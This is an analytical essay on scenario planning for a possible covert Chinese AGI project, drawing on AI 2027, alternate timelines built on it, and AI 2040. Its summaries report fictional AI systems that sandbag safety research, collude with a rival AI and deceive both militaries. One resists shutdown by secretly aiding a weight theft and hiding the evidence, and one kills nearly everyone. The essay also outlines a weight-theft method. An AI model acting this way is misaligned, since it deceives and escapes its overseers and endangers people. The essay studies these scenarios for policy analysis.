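# Branching scenarios for AI futures and the case of a covert Chinese AGI project

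## What scenario planning is and what counts as a covert national project

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for the future without trying to predict it. Planners write a few plausible, distinct accounts of how events could unfold, then work out what they would do in each. Military analysts developed the method in the 1950s, the oil company Shell adopted it around 1970, and forecasters have recently applied it to artificial intelligence.

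One problem they have applied it to is how a government should prepare for a rival's secret project to build AI as capable as people when it has not seen such a project but cannot rule one out. Past cases are little help, since nobody knows of a secret project of this sort that succeeded. A lack of evidence is not much help either, because a well-hidden project would leave little. The government still has to choose a policy, and it risks learning of a real project too late if it ignores the possibility, or taking on the dangers of a race needlessly if it races and no project exists.

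### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and people checked, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Other definitions it lists require a system to match the best human professionals at virtually everything, or to pursue complex goals without being told how. Forecasts depend heavily on the definition. In a survey of AI researchers that the report cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Two officials who both warn of a "secret AGI project" may therefore mean very different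 things. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Sarma and colleagues also separate the moment when a capability first exists, probably inside the organisation that developed it, from its wide deployment and its effects on society. A covert project would stay at the first stage for as long as it could. It would release no products during that time, so outsiders would lack the evidence they usually use to judge a country's AI.

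Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI. Because chips differ in strength, analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the compute of one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. Ten thousand chips that are each twice as fast as an H100 count as 20,000 H100e. This lets analysts compare a hidden stock of chips with a declared one, though the conversion is rough because a chip can be twice as fast as an H100 at one kind of work but not at another. More compute does not always mean a proportionally longer lead in AI. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind.

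Training a model produces its weights, the billions of numerical values that determine how the system processes information (Barik, *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI*). Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it, so theft is a possible shortcut for a covert project. TIME's *Exclusive Report*, from April 2025, covers a study in which the consultancy Gladstone AI warned that intruders could steal closely guarded models from American data centres.

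### From nuclear war to oil

Scenario planning came out of American planning for nuclear war. Mitchell, in *Scenario Planning for the Twenty-first-Century Military Strategist*, credits its refinement to Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist who later founded the Hudson Institute. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, traces its spread from thermonuclear defence projects into company planning in the late 1960s. Kahn used "scenario" to mean a hypothetical sequence of events, told in some detail, that could plausibly lead to the situation the analyst has in mind. In the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, he gives several reasons for writing them. One is that no two nuclear-armed powers had fought a nuclear war, so analysts needed invented case histories to make up for the shortage of real ones. Another is that working in detail forces analysts to face awkward dynamics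 that are easy to skip in the abstract.

Kahn answered two criticisms of scenarios. Some critics said that only a paranoid mind could invent such plots, and he replied that such plots occur in the real world and planners have to prepare for them. Others said that scenarios drift away from reality and mislead. He replied that a scenario isn't meant to predict, so critics should fault the particular scenario and not the method. This second reply is a little too easy, because if a bad scenario can't count against the method, the method needs some other test. The obvious one is whether people who use scenarios go on to judge better, and experiments on that have had mixed results.

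Pierre Wack, an economist in Shell's French arm, knew Kahn's work and tried his method on the French energy market. He built four scenarios from two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would keep or loosen the rules that favoured its national oil companies. Wack wrote in *Scenarios* (1985) that these led to obvious, conflicting strategies and gave no help in choosing among them. Shell's top managers later saw four scenarios for the whole company and could not work out what to do from them either.

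Wack's remedy was to separate uncertainties from what he called predetermined elements, which are events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet arrived. When heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, for example, people downstream can know that a flood is coming days before they see it. His team studied the oil producers one by one and concluded that no country had both ample reserves and a use for all the money that pumping them would bring. A squeeze on supply was therefore coming, though its date was uncertain. The same distinction applies to AI. The chips a country has already bought and the power stations it has already built limit what it could do in secret over the next few years, but whether its leaders will decide to do anything in secret is uncertain.

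Shell's 1972 scenarios prepared the company for an oil disruption but placed it in 1975, and the embargo came in the autumn of 1973. By Wack's own account, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios in the months after hearing them. Nearly every introduction to scenario planning cites this case as a success, but the main account of it comes from one of the people who did the work. Harvard Business Review (2013) argues that prediction was never really the point of Shell's practice. That fits the record, but it also makes it harder to show that the practice has failed.

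### Forms

Scenario methods have no agreed classification. In *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning*, Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005) tried to clear up confusion over definitions and identified three schools. For AI, it is more useful to sort the methods by what the writer decides first than by school.

Wack's French exercise fixed two drivers, and workshops still often do the same. The resulting grid is quick to build but leaves out everything not on its axes. Some groups have responded by adding axes. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, described the future of advanced AI with nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 combinations. It threw out the combinations that looked inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and sorted the rest into about ten groups. One of the nine questions is whether the American and Chinese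 governments have both launched big projects to outpace each other, but its definition doesn't require those projects to be secret.

A grid yields end states, but for a covert project the order of events matters more, including who knew what and how many months passed before the other side found out. A narrative with branch points can show this. Kahn already wrote of "branching points dependent upon critical choices", and the best-known recent example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story with two endings.

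Backward planning starts with an outcome to reach or avoid and asks what sequence of events could lead there. In the Hudson Institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future*, Kahn calls this the normative approach. Suppose the outcome to avoid is that a hidden project reaches superintelligence before anyone notices it. To get there, the project must have had a large stock of chips, electricity to run them, good enough algorithms and a staff that kept quiet, all for long enough. An intelligence agency could look for each of these. Kahn usually preferred to work forward from the present, and he conceded that a backward path may need some implausible steps to connect the present to the chosen outcome.

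### How to build a branching narrative

The writers begin with the opening events that all versions share. They specify the date, the chips each country has, how good the models are, and what each government believes about the other. If they leave these details vague, two versions can diverge for reasons that nobody chose.

Scenario planners then pick a branch point, the event or decision where the scenarios diverge. It should be something that could go either way and that would matter. For a covert project under an arms-control deal, a natural choice is the meeting where a country's leaders decide whether to declare all their chips.

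At that point the writers change one assumption. In one version the leaders declare everything, and in the other they leave, say, 50,000 H100e undeclared. The writers change only one because if the hidden team also made a lucky discovery and the inspectors lost their funding, a reader couldn't tell which of the three changes caused the harm.

Most of the work is tracing the consequences. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on automating scenario planning, illustrates the main hazard with a simplified version of Shell's oil crisis scenario. If the oil producers impose an embargo and then fall out with one another, but the embargo stays in force, the story contradicts itself even though each event is possible when it happens. The equivalent mistake here would be a project that stays hidden while it draws as much power as a large city. The scenario also has to include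 the other side's responses, because a government that suspects cheating will react. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started over.

Indicators come last. They are observable signs that would be more likely if one branch were coming true than if another were. Suppose a government puts the chance of a covert project at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and then sees a sign that is three times as likely if the project exists as if it does not. The odds become 3 to 19, and the chance rises to about 14%. A sign that is equally likely in both branches leaves the chance at 5%, however alarming it looks. New power lines are probably such a sign in a country that is building data centres everywhere.

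Sarma and colleagues recommend tying such signs to triggers for a change of plan. In their examples, which concern AI in general, planners should revise any assumption that AGI is far off once systems can finish several weeks of software work on their own or automate more than half of AI research. Signs of a covert project are harder to find, since the people who run it know roughly what outsiders look for and will try to hide it.

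### Forecasts, recommendations, games and plans

Unlike a forecast, a scenario doesn't come with a probability that can later be scored against what happened. Abdelwahed and colleagues gave their program the relations among six countries as of January 2021 and had it generate every outcome that five events could produce. The set included all three wars that broke out among those countries by January 2026. The result is weak as a prediction, because the program gave no outcome a probability and the researchers built it after the wars had begun. But it does show that the set was wide enough to include what happened, which is a reasonable standard for scenarios.

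*AI 2027* falls between the two. Its authors aimed for predictive accuracy, and when they published, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were later. Even the most likely year for an event can be one in which it probably won't happen, so readers who took the title as a deadline misread it.

A prescriptive scenario shows how a recommended plan would play out. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which the group behind *AI 2027* published in July 2026, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. The project recommends this agreement but does not expect it, though it does intend the events that follow as predictions. It calls its test scenario scrutiny, which means trying to write a plausible, step-by-step story in which a policy succeeds and seeing where the story becomes hard to write. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes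 Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that such a test cannot simply assume the political transformation the policy depends on. He is right that the story is no evidence that the two governments would sign. But it could still show whether the deal would hold once signed, which is the stage at which a covert project would threaten it.

In a tabletop exercise, people play the governments, companies or AI systems in a scenario and make their decisions. The format is attractive because the author does not control the plot, so a player may do something that no author would have written.

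Scenarios help planners write contingency plans, which set out who will do what if a given event occurs. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its odds, and they want governments to treat AGI the same way. That seems right, but no government can prepare equally for everything, so officials still need probabilities when they divide a budget. Conditional forecasts are more useful for this, because officials can't tell much from a 20% chance alone about whether a particular policy would raise or lower it.

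### Why detail lowers probability

A detailed story is a chain of events, and the chance of the whole chain follows from the product rule:

$$P(A_1 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } A_5) = P(A_1)\times P(A_2 \mid A_1)\times \dots \times P(A_5 \mid A_1,\dots,A_4)$$

The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor is a conditional probability, the chance of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened. In one possible story, a government decides to hide a project, sets aside enough chips, escapes detection, keeps pace with its rivals and turns the result into a decisive advantage. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a chance of 0.8^5, or about 33%. The story is about twice as likely to be false as true, even though each step is likely. With ten such steps, the chance falls to about 11%.

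Shell used this arithmetic with its own managers. In one of its 1972 scenarios, oil stayed plentiful. Wack's team nicknamed it "three miracles" because three unlikely things had to happen at once. The first was a run of luck in exploration. Shell's specialists gave each oil province a 30% chance of yielding the necessary reserves, but only a very small chance that all of them would. If there were three provinces and their outcomes were independent, the chance would be 2.7%.

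The steps in a scenario may not be independent, which is why the multiplication rule uses conditional probabilities. A state that can hide its chips can probably also keep its engineers quiet, so the second step is more likely if the first has happened. Multiplying their separate probabilities as if the steps were independent gives a figure that is too low.

An event can be much more likely than any one detailed scenario in which it happens. If a covert project could come about in four mutually exclusive ways, each with a 5% chance, the chance of a covert project is 20%. A government would therefore be wrong to dismiss the danger just because one published scenario looks far-fetched.

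The chance that a branch begins is also separate from the chance of an outcome once it has begun. Friedman reports that *AI 2040* gives its plan a 3 to 15% chance of happening, depending on the author, and gives the agreement, if it is signed, roughly a 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 1.4 to 7% that the countries sign the agreement and it then collapses or is seriously impaired.

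The covert branch has the same structure. To win, a hidden project would have to stay undetected and progress fast enough. In a passage quoted by a commenter on its blog, the AI Futures Project puts the chance of both at less than 10% in its scenario and concludes that the strategy would not be worth attempting. That conclusion also assumes that Chinese leaders would make a similar estimate and that they want victory. The commenter disputes the second assumption, because an agreement slows the United States whether or not the hidden project succeeds, and that could be enough for China. On this view, the estimate could be accurate and still be a poor guide to how likely China is to try.

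### Three things people call a covert project

Broadly, a covert project is a state AI programme whose existence or true scale is hidden from rivals. The term covers three situations that leave different evidence.

In a secret programme, the state conceals the effort from the start, and its rivals do not know that it exists. The standard comparison is the wartime Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the best evidence on how long such concealment lasts comes from the secret weapons programmes of the twentieth century. The comparison can mislead, because people also use the name for projects that are not secret. TIME reports that some people in Washington and Silicon Valley are calling for a "Manhattan Project" for AI, but they do so in public and mostly mean a large national effort, which need not be secret.

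Hidden progress means that outsiders know who the developers are but not exactly what they have. China's leading AI companies are the present-day case. Barik reports that an independent group, Unemployment Labs, examined the published weights of six Chinese models and found numerical traces matching Nvidia's Blackwell chips, whose export to China requires American approval. The traces identify the hardware that set a model's starting values, which may differ from the hardware that trained it, and they do not show whether the chips were ever in China. The investigators already knew who the companies were and were trying to establish what hardware they had used.

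In a secret defection, a state signs an agreement and declares most of its chips, but keeps a hidden effort going with the rest or with chips diverted from declared stocks or supply chains into undeclared use. This is the covert Chinese project of *AI 2040*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* relays the authors' estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, which leaves 1.5% that could be used to cheat. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, includes his argument that a project on smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. How far that holds depends on how much the open projects slow down, since 1.5% of the world's chips is very little against rivals at full speed but goes further against rivals who have agreed to hold back. The historical parallels are states that kept making a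 weapon after signing a treaty against it.

A project can move from one of these situations to another without changing what it does. A known company with an undisclosed data centre breaks no promise to a foreign government. If its own government then signs an agreement to declare every data centre but omits this one, the omission violates the agreement.

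## AI 2027 and the alternate timelines built on it

*AI 2027*, a month-by-month story published in April 2025, describes a Chinese project whose progress is hidden. American officials know which company runs the project and where its biggest data centre is, but not exactly how good its models are. No treaty forbids the work, so it isn't a secret defection. The story is still relevant to covert projects because its outcome depends on how much danger a government accepts at home to stay ahead abroad, a decision that any covert project could force on a rival government. Two later stories change some of *AI 2027*'s assumptions, and in one of the new endings China wins outright.

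### How the authors wrote it

The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. He worked with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, who had backgrounds in forecasting, AI safety and AI policy, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material to make it readable. The team wrote each period of the scenario by asking what would happen next, and went through many complete drafts before reaching one they found plausible.

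AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores up to the end of 2026. After that, AI systems in the story do much of the AI research, which makes the old trends a poor guide, so the scenario relies more on judgement, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that they know much less about this period. The takeoff, meaning the period from AI that outperforms the best human programmers to superintelligence, lasts nine months in the story, from March to December 2027. They think it could plausibly go about five times faster or slower, which gives a range from under two months to almost four years. At the fast end, the American takeoff would finish before a Chinese project two months behind had begun its own, while at the slow end the two-month gap would hardly matter.

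Writing a scenario by repeatedly asking what happens next tends to leave out surprises, and redrafting doesn't fix this. Suppose a story has ten periods, each with a 20% chance of an upset that nobody would pick as the most likely next event. The chance of at least one upset is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, yet a writer who picks the most likely event each time will include none. *AI 2027* does include shocks, among them a theft and a leak to a newspaper, but many people already expected these. The method will still tend to leave out a secret programme that nobody suspected.

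In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo wrote a similar scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like". AI 2027 says the earlier scenario got many things wrong but foresaw AI systems that reason step by step in text, the practice of giving them more compute while they answer, training runs costing $100 million, and sweeping American controls on chip exports. The list is impressive, but Kokotajlo and his co-authors compiled it themselves, without specifying the errors. Only the export controls concern government action, so the scenario is better evidence that Kokotajlo can foresee technical trends than that he can foresee decisions in Beijing.

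AI 2027 has two endings that start from the same branch point. The "race" ending was written first and follows the course of events that seemed most plausible. The "slowdown" ending was added to show a more hopeful outcome as well, and it follows the course that seemed most likely to leave humans in control. Part of its outcome was therefore fixed in advance, which makes it closer to Kahn's backward planning than to a second forward run. Readers who compare the endings to judge the effect of the choice at the branch point will probably overestimate it, because the slowdown ending also includes whatever good luck it needed.

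### China's route to the branch point

In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues call the leading American developer "OpenBrain" and the leading Chinese one "DeepCent" to avoid singling out real companies. In the scenario, China has about 3 million H100 equivalents in mid-2026, twice as many as a year before but only 12% of the world's AI compute. Of the 1.5 million added that year, 800,000 come from Huawei's chips, 450,000 (30%) from smuggled Nvidia chips and 250,000 from legal imports. DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models.

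At this point China's leader, who had preferred factories to software companies, commits the state to AI and begins to nationalise AI research. The companies first share ideas, then data and compute, and over the following year their best researchers merge into a group that DeepCent leads. The state sets up a Centralised Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a giant data centre and secure housing for the staff, and sends it more than 80% of new AI chips. The zone has enough power for what would be the largest single cluster in the world. Any satellite can photograph the plant, so the zone's existence is not secret. The zone protects its contents by keeping its networks disconnected from the outside, and hackers struggle to get in.

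China's weaker models also slow its research, and more chips don't solve that. Its intelligence agencies believe they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. Stealing early would get them a weaker model, but if they wait, they may no longer be able to steal one. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, a model that roughly triples the speed of OpenBrain's research on algorithms.

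In AI 2027's account of the theft, an insider's credentials give the attackers control of about 25 servers that run copies of the model. The attackers extract the encryption keys, wait for a routine update and then send out about 4% of the weights, roughly 100 gigabytes, from each server. At just under a gigabyte a second, each transfer takes a couple of minutes and causes no suspicious spike in traffic. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours. An AI system that monitors the network still detects the theft, and the company tells the White House. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the method "fast but non-covert". The United States retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but by then 40% of China's AI compute, about 2 million H100 equivalents, is inside the zone, and the attacks do little damage.

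By August 2027 in the scenario, DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain, even though China has just 10% of the world's AI compute, compared with 20% for OpenBrain and 70% for all American companies together. The real compute gap looks wider. American companies in the scenario have seven times as much compute as China, while 80,000 Hours estimated that the United States had roughly 16 times as much. The same estimate put the real lag in models at about six and a half months, close to what AI 2027 guessed for mid-2026.

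OpenBrain's two-month lead over DeepCent is much larger than it sounds because AI is speeding up research. AI 2027 measures this with a "progress multiplier", which is how many times faster research on algorithms goes with AI than without it. OpenBrain's multiplier is 10 in June and 25 in August. DeepCent's is 10 in August, which fits a two-month lag. In those two months, OpenBrain has made between 20 and 50 months of progress at the old human pace. The gap is also about to widen. The White House has caught the last Chinese spy by wiretapping OpenBrain's employees and has tightened export controls again, and DeepCent now has to train its own models.

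### The vote

In September OpenBrain has a new model, Agent-4, that does AI research better than any human. Its safety team finds signs that the model is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers intended. Copies of Agent-4 get better at some safety research when the team adds random noise to them, as though the noise had disrupted an effort to do that work badly. Probes of the model's internal activity also flag thoughts about deception where the task gives no reason for them. Each sign could have an innocent explanation, and the probes are known for false alarms. A whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and in October a joint committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the model.

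AI 2027 branches at the committee's vote on whether to carry on or slow down. The vote is 6–4 to carry on in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so the endings differ by two people's votes. The main argument for carrying on is that OpenBrain would lose its lead over DeepCent if fixing the problem took longer than two months and China didn't also stop. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain does lose its lead after retraining a safer and weaker model in October, and by December the United States and China have AI of about the same ability.

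That whole argument depends on a two-month lead, which the committee treats as settled but which would in reality be a shaky intelligence estimate. If officials suspected that China had a better model than it showed, they would have to assume a smaller lead, and the case for racing would look stronger even if the suspicion was false. Fear of a covert project could therefore cause much of the harm that a real one would. China may also be further behind than it seems, but a committee afraid of losing is unlikely to give that possibility equal weight.

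The nearest thing to a secret AGI project in *AI 2027* is American. About 200 OpenBrain researchers and 50 American officials are in the circle that knows what Agent-2 can do. Allied governments are outside it, and the British AI Security Institute can't test models that OpenBrain uses only internally. But China has had spies in OpenBrain for years, and until August 2027 the Chinese government knows far more about the American project than the American public does.

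China is also the side that seeks a treaty, but its overtures in August 2027 fail. In the race ending, China's leader offers large concessions in November, partly because his experts have made him afraid of misalignment, but the US president refuses because America is ahead. *AI 2040*, a later work by the same authors, examines what happens if the United States agrees to a deal and China cheats on it.

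### What becomes of China's AI

In the race ending, DeepCent falls three months behind by November 2027. It then stops mattering as a rival because its next model, DeepCent-2, is also misaligned, which its owners don't see. DeepCent-2 recognises what its American counterpart is doing, and the two systems agree to support each other against the humans. Each persuades its own military that the other country is building terrible weapons. In 2029 the two governments sign a peace deal that replaces both systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to serve both nations but actually serves the two AIs, and it kills nearly everyone in 2030.

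In the slowdown ending, the American AI ends up aligned. The president uses emergency powers to merge the trailing American companies into OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. China is too far behind to slow down and check its own model, so its leaders settle for a quick alignment method that seems to work but doesn't. American diplomats offer tests that would expose the problem, but the Chinese run them on computers whose security DeepCent-2 may already control, and the results show nothing wrong. In July 2028 DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China to the American AI in return for a share of the resources of space, and in 2030 the two systems help to bring down the Chinese government in a bloodless coup.

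The American vote changes the fate of humanity in the story but does little for the Chinese state, whose own AI betrays it in both endings. Both betrayals happen because China is behind and feels it can't spare the time to find out whether its AI is safe. I expect this pressure to be stronger for a covert project, which would have fewer chips and couldn't invite outside experts to look for problems.

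The treaties in both endings also address secret defection. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the two countries gradually replace their AI chips with chips that can run only the treaty's AI. Once most chips on both sides have been replaced, the AI running most of each country's infrastructure is bound to uphold the treaty and will look for violations itself, so inspectors don't need to find every hidden data centre. This might work, but it depends on an AI that both governments can trust, and in the race ending the same mechanism gives a hostile AI control of the world. A treaty made before a trustworthy AI exists has to rely on inspectors and records of chip sales.

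### Three American rivals and an AI that resists

Writers have since built alternate timelines on *AI 2027*. One, written in early 2026 in a research training programme with help from the AI Futures Project, keeps the 2027 dates to limit the number of changes. Its two main changes are that OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, each only a month behind, and that Agent-4 tries to survive, whereas in the original slowdown ending it submits to being shut down.

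As in the original, China steals Agent-2 and the theft is noticed. China then steals a second model, which doesn't happen in the original. Agent-4, which handles much of OpenBrain's security, expects its developers to shut it down, so it lets the next Chinese attempt succeed and hides the evidence. Even the hackers don't know it helped them. At DeepCent, the stolen model secretly begins working with the Chinese one, and by November China is ahead. American intelligence can tell that DeepCent's new model is far better than the one from two months before, but doesn't know why.

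This progress is hidden much more completely than any in *AI 2027*, and the change that led to it had nothing to do with China. *AI 2027* assumes that a theft of weights would set off alarms because human spies would have to get past an AI guard. If the guard helps the thief, there may be no alarm. A government that judged its rival's progress by the thefts it detected would then be badly wrong without knowing it.

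The story ends with a three-way bargain among AI systems and with an arms-control treaty. For the first months of the treaty, the signatories turn off about 90% of the world's AI compute, cut the fast links between the chips that stay on, and hope that undeclared chips come to less than 5% of the total. If 10% of chips are running legally and up to 5% are hidden, the hidden stock could be half the size of the legal one. The legal chips can't train new models, so cheating gives the greatest advantage when everyone else has stopped.

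The author changed more than two things, though. Alignment is also slightly easier in this version, the American government is somewhat more competent, and AI systems are better at manipulating people. When the president decides to shut down Agent-4, readers can't tell whether that is because rival companies could offer a safer model or because the author made the government more competent. The story is useful for showing that an AI's resistance could lead to an undetected theft, but it can't show how likely that is.

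### A takeoff delayed to the 2030s

A second variation, *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (romeo, 2025), changes the dates. Romeo Dean, who posts online under his first name, co-wrote *AI 2027* with four others. He spent three Sundays writing this scenario, which he considered his central expectation. In it, AI companies spend the late 2020s competing for users, and AI gradually takes over ordinary office work. The story splits into two versions around the end of 2032, when AI systems can do all the programming at AI companies. The versions differ in how fast progress is after that.

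The extra years matter to China because they give it time to build its own chip industry. The hard part is lithography, the step in which a machine prints circuits onto silicon, where the Dutch company ASML leads the world. romeo puts China about 15 years behind ASML in 2023. In the story, the government triples its chip subsidies from $40 billion to $120 billion a year, and by early 2031 the lag is down to eight years. By then, the ratio of Western to Chinese AI chip production, adjusted for quality, has also fallen from ten to two in six years, which is a factor of 5^(1/6), or about 1.31, each year. At this rate, China closes the remaining factor of two in about two and a half years and draws level in the second half of 2033.

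In the fast version, this comes too late. An American company finds a new kind of algorithm and has superintelligence within months. Chinese spies can get the code for the model that made the discovery, but China can't reproduce the training run, which took over six months and used a huge amount of user data. The company then loses control of its AI, as in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

In the slow version, superintelligence is about 18 months away, and progress depends on AI systems learning from the work people give them. China has five times as many robots, more researchers, and chips at a fifth of the price its American rivals pay. It takes the lead in 2034. The United States turns to sabotage, China blockades Taiwan, and the conflict grows into a war between drones and robots, which China wins. China reaches superintelligence first, in 2035, with an AI aligned with the Communist Party.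 Other countries keep their land, and China takes 95% of the galaxies. romeo tentatively thinks China would most likely behave this mildly, but says it could behave much worse. He quotes Kokotajlo, who is "quite worried" that it would.

In this version, the two governments meet in late 2033 and agree to keep humans in charge of military AI and to ban some uses of AI in biology and chemistry. Both secretly break the agreement, and both know from their spies that the other is cheating. The agreement restrains neither side, but neither has an interest in saying so. Detecting a violation is useful to a government only if it has a better response than violating the agreement too.

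This pair of branches isolates the effect of takeoff speed, and its lesson about China is plausible. If takeoff is fast, whoever has the most compute when it begins probably wins. Most of that compute already exists, so the stock of chips is, in Wack's terms, predetermined. If takeoff is slow, that stock can still change, and the winner is more likely to be the country that can build the most chips, power stations and robots along the way.

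The two branches differ in learning method as well as speed, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of speed. The slow branch's new method still resembles the old one, so ten years of safety research still applies to it. That is why China keeps control of its AI and the Americans in the other branch don't. romeo warns readers about this and says he doesn't think China is inherently more likely to prevent an AI takeover. He also became less confident about China's progress in lithography after talking to experts. The pace in the story had been his median guess, but he now gives only about a 30% chance that China moves that fast. China's victory requires that pace, or something that makes up for slower progress, as well as a slow takeoff.

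The five endings compare as follows.

| Story and ending | China's best position | Who controls China's AI | What happens to the Chinese state |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | Two months behind | No one in China | Dies with nearly everyone in 2030 |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | Level in December 2027 | No one in China | Falls in a coup in 2030 |
| Three American rivals | Ahead in November 2027 | No one in China | Falls to an American-led world government |
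| *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, fast | Behind | Makes no difference | Loses out with everyone else to an American AI |
| *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, slow | Ahead from 2034 | The Communist Party | Wins |

This doesn't imply a one-in-five chance that China wins, because the people behind these stories worked together and share assumptions about how AI is likely to behave. An experimenter who changes one condition can repeat the trial to see how much the result varies by chance. A writer who changes one premise gets only one new story, and can't separate the effect of the premise from the other choices made while writing. Several teams could approximate a repeat trial by writing forward from the same changed premise without seeing one another's drafts. If China stole the weights undetected in most of their stories, the premise would probably be responsible. Kokotajlo and colleagues explored many other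 branches while writing, and offered prizes for alternative scenarios. Publishing the discarded drafts would have been an easy first step toward this kind of comparison.

### Dates and grades

The authors could consider 2027 the most likely year for AGI even though their medians were later. For example, a forecast might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the remaining 45% spread over later years at a few per cent each. The most likely year is then 2027, but there is an 80% chance that AGI doesn't arrive that year, and the median is 2030 because the running total doesn't pass 50% until then. Lifland's actual median for AI that could replace the best programmers was 2030. The authors added a note to the website in November 2025 to prevent misunderstandings about this, but the misunderstandings were predictable and the note came late.

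AI 2027 contains many numerical forecasts, so Kokotajlo and colleagues could check it against events. They had forecast that in mid-2025 AI agents would solve 85% of a standard set of programming problems and 65% of a set of basic computer tasks. When they graded their predictions for 2025, they found that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they later put the figure nearer 75%. They deserve credit for doing this publicly, though they were grading their own predictions.

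The story puts its first superhuman programmer 23 months after publication. If the slower pace continued, that milestone would take 35 months at 65% of the story's pace and fall in March 2028, or in late 2027 at 75%. The committee's vote, 30 months after publication in the story, would move to early 2029 or August 2028. These delays of several months to a year or so are small compared with the disagreement among experts about when AGI will arrive.

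The grades are almost no help in judging AI 2027's predictions about China, such as whether it nationalises its AI companies. The 2025 chapters are about products, test scores and spending, and China's government doesn't act until mid-2026.

### The trouble with the timelines model

The most serious criticism of the method concerns the model behind the dates. It uses data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. The model also gives substantial weight to the possibility that the doublings get faster. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal argued that this assumption largely determined the forecast dates, regardless of the data.

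The arithmetic bears him out. If the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes a fraction *r* of the time of the one before, then *n* doublings take

$$T = d\,\frac{1-r^{n}}{1-r}$$

If AI can do 15-minute tasks today and replacing a programmer requires tasks of about a working year, or 2,000 hours, task length must double 13 times. This takes 52 months if each doubling takes four months, but 30 months if each doubling after the first is 10% faster than the last, so that *r* is 0.9. If AI can do only tasks a sixteenth as long today, four more doublings are needed. The steady trend then takes 68 months, 16 more than before, while the accelerating trend takes 33, about three and a half more. The accelerating trend can never take more than 40 months, however many doublings remain. Its forecast therefore depends mainly on the assumption of acceleration, and the evidence for that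 was a few years of data.

The authors accepted part of this criticism. In July 2025 they changed the model, which made its median a year and a half later, but they still considered 2027 a serious possibility. In December they replaced a graph on the website because they had generated its main curve incorrectly. They also pointed out that they had never relied on the model alone, and that their own medians were somewhat later than its output because they allowed for things it left out. That is a fair reply, but it means the dates depended more on personal judgement than the graphs suggested.

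Their broader defence is that the plot depends on the speed of the takeoff, and would go much the same way in 2030 or 2035. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* partly supports this, because its fast branch begins five years later and still ends with an American company losing control of its AI. I find the defence less convincing for China. Five years is long enough to build a chip industry, and a China with as many chips as the United States would not need to steal a model to compete, and might have less reason to hide.

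### A reader in the White House

In May 2025 the American vice president, JD Vance, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the government might have to pause AI if it became dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause as well. The majority on the story's committee reasons the same way when it votes to continue. Vance may not have got the argument from the story, since American politicians had made it for years, and the interview doesn't show that the scenario changed any policy.

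## AI 2040: Plan A and its alternative plans

*AI 2040: Plan A* starts from much the same race as *AI 2027*, but the United States and China stop it by agreeing to slow down. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, when the companies in the story would have built it without the agreement. The AI Futures Project named the story "Plan A" to mark it as a recommendation. Four of its six authors also wrote *AI 2027*. The other two are Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum.

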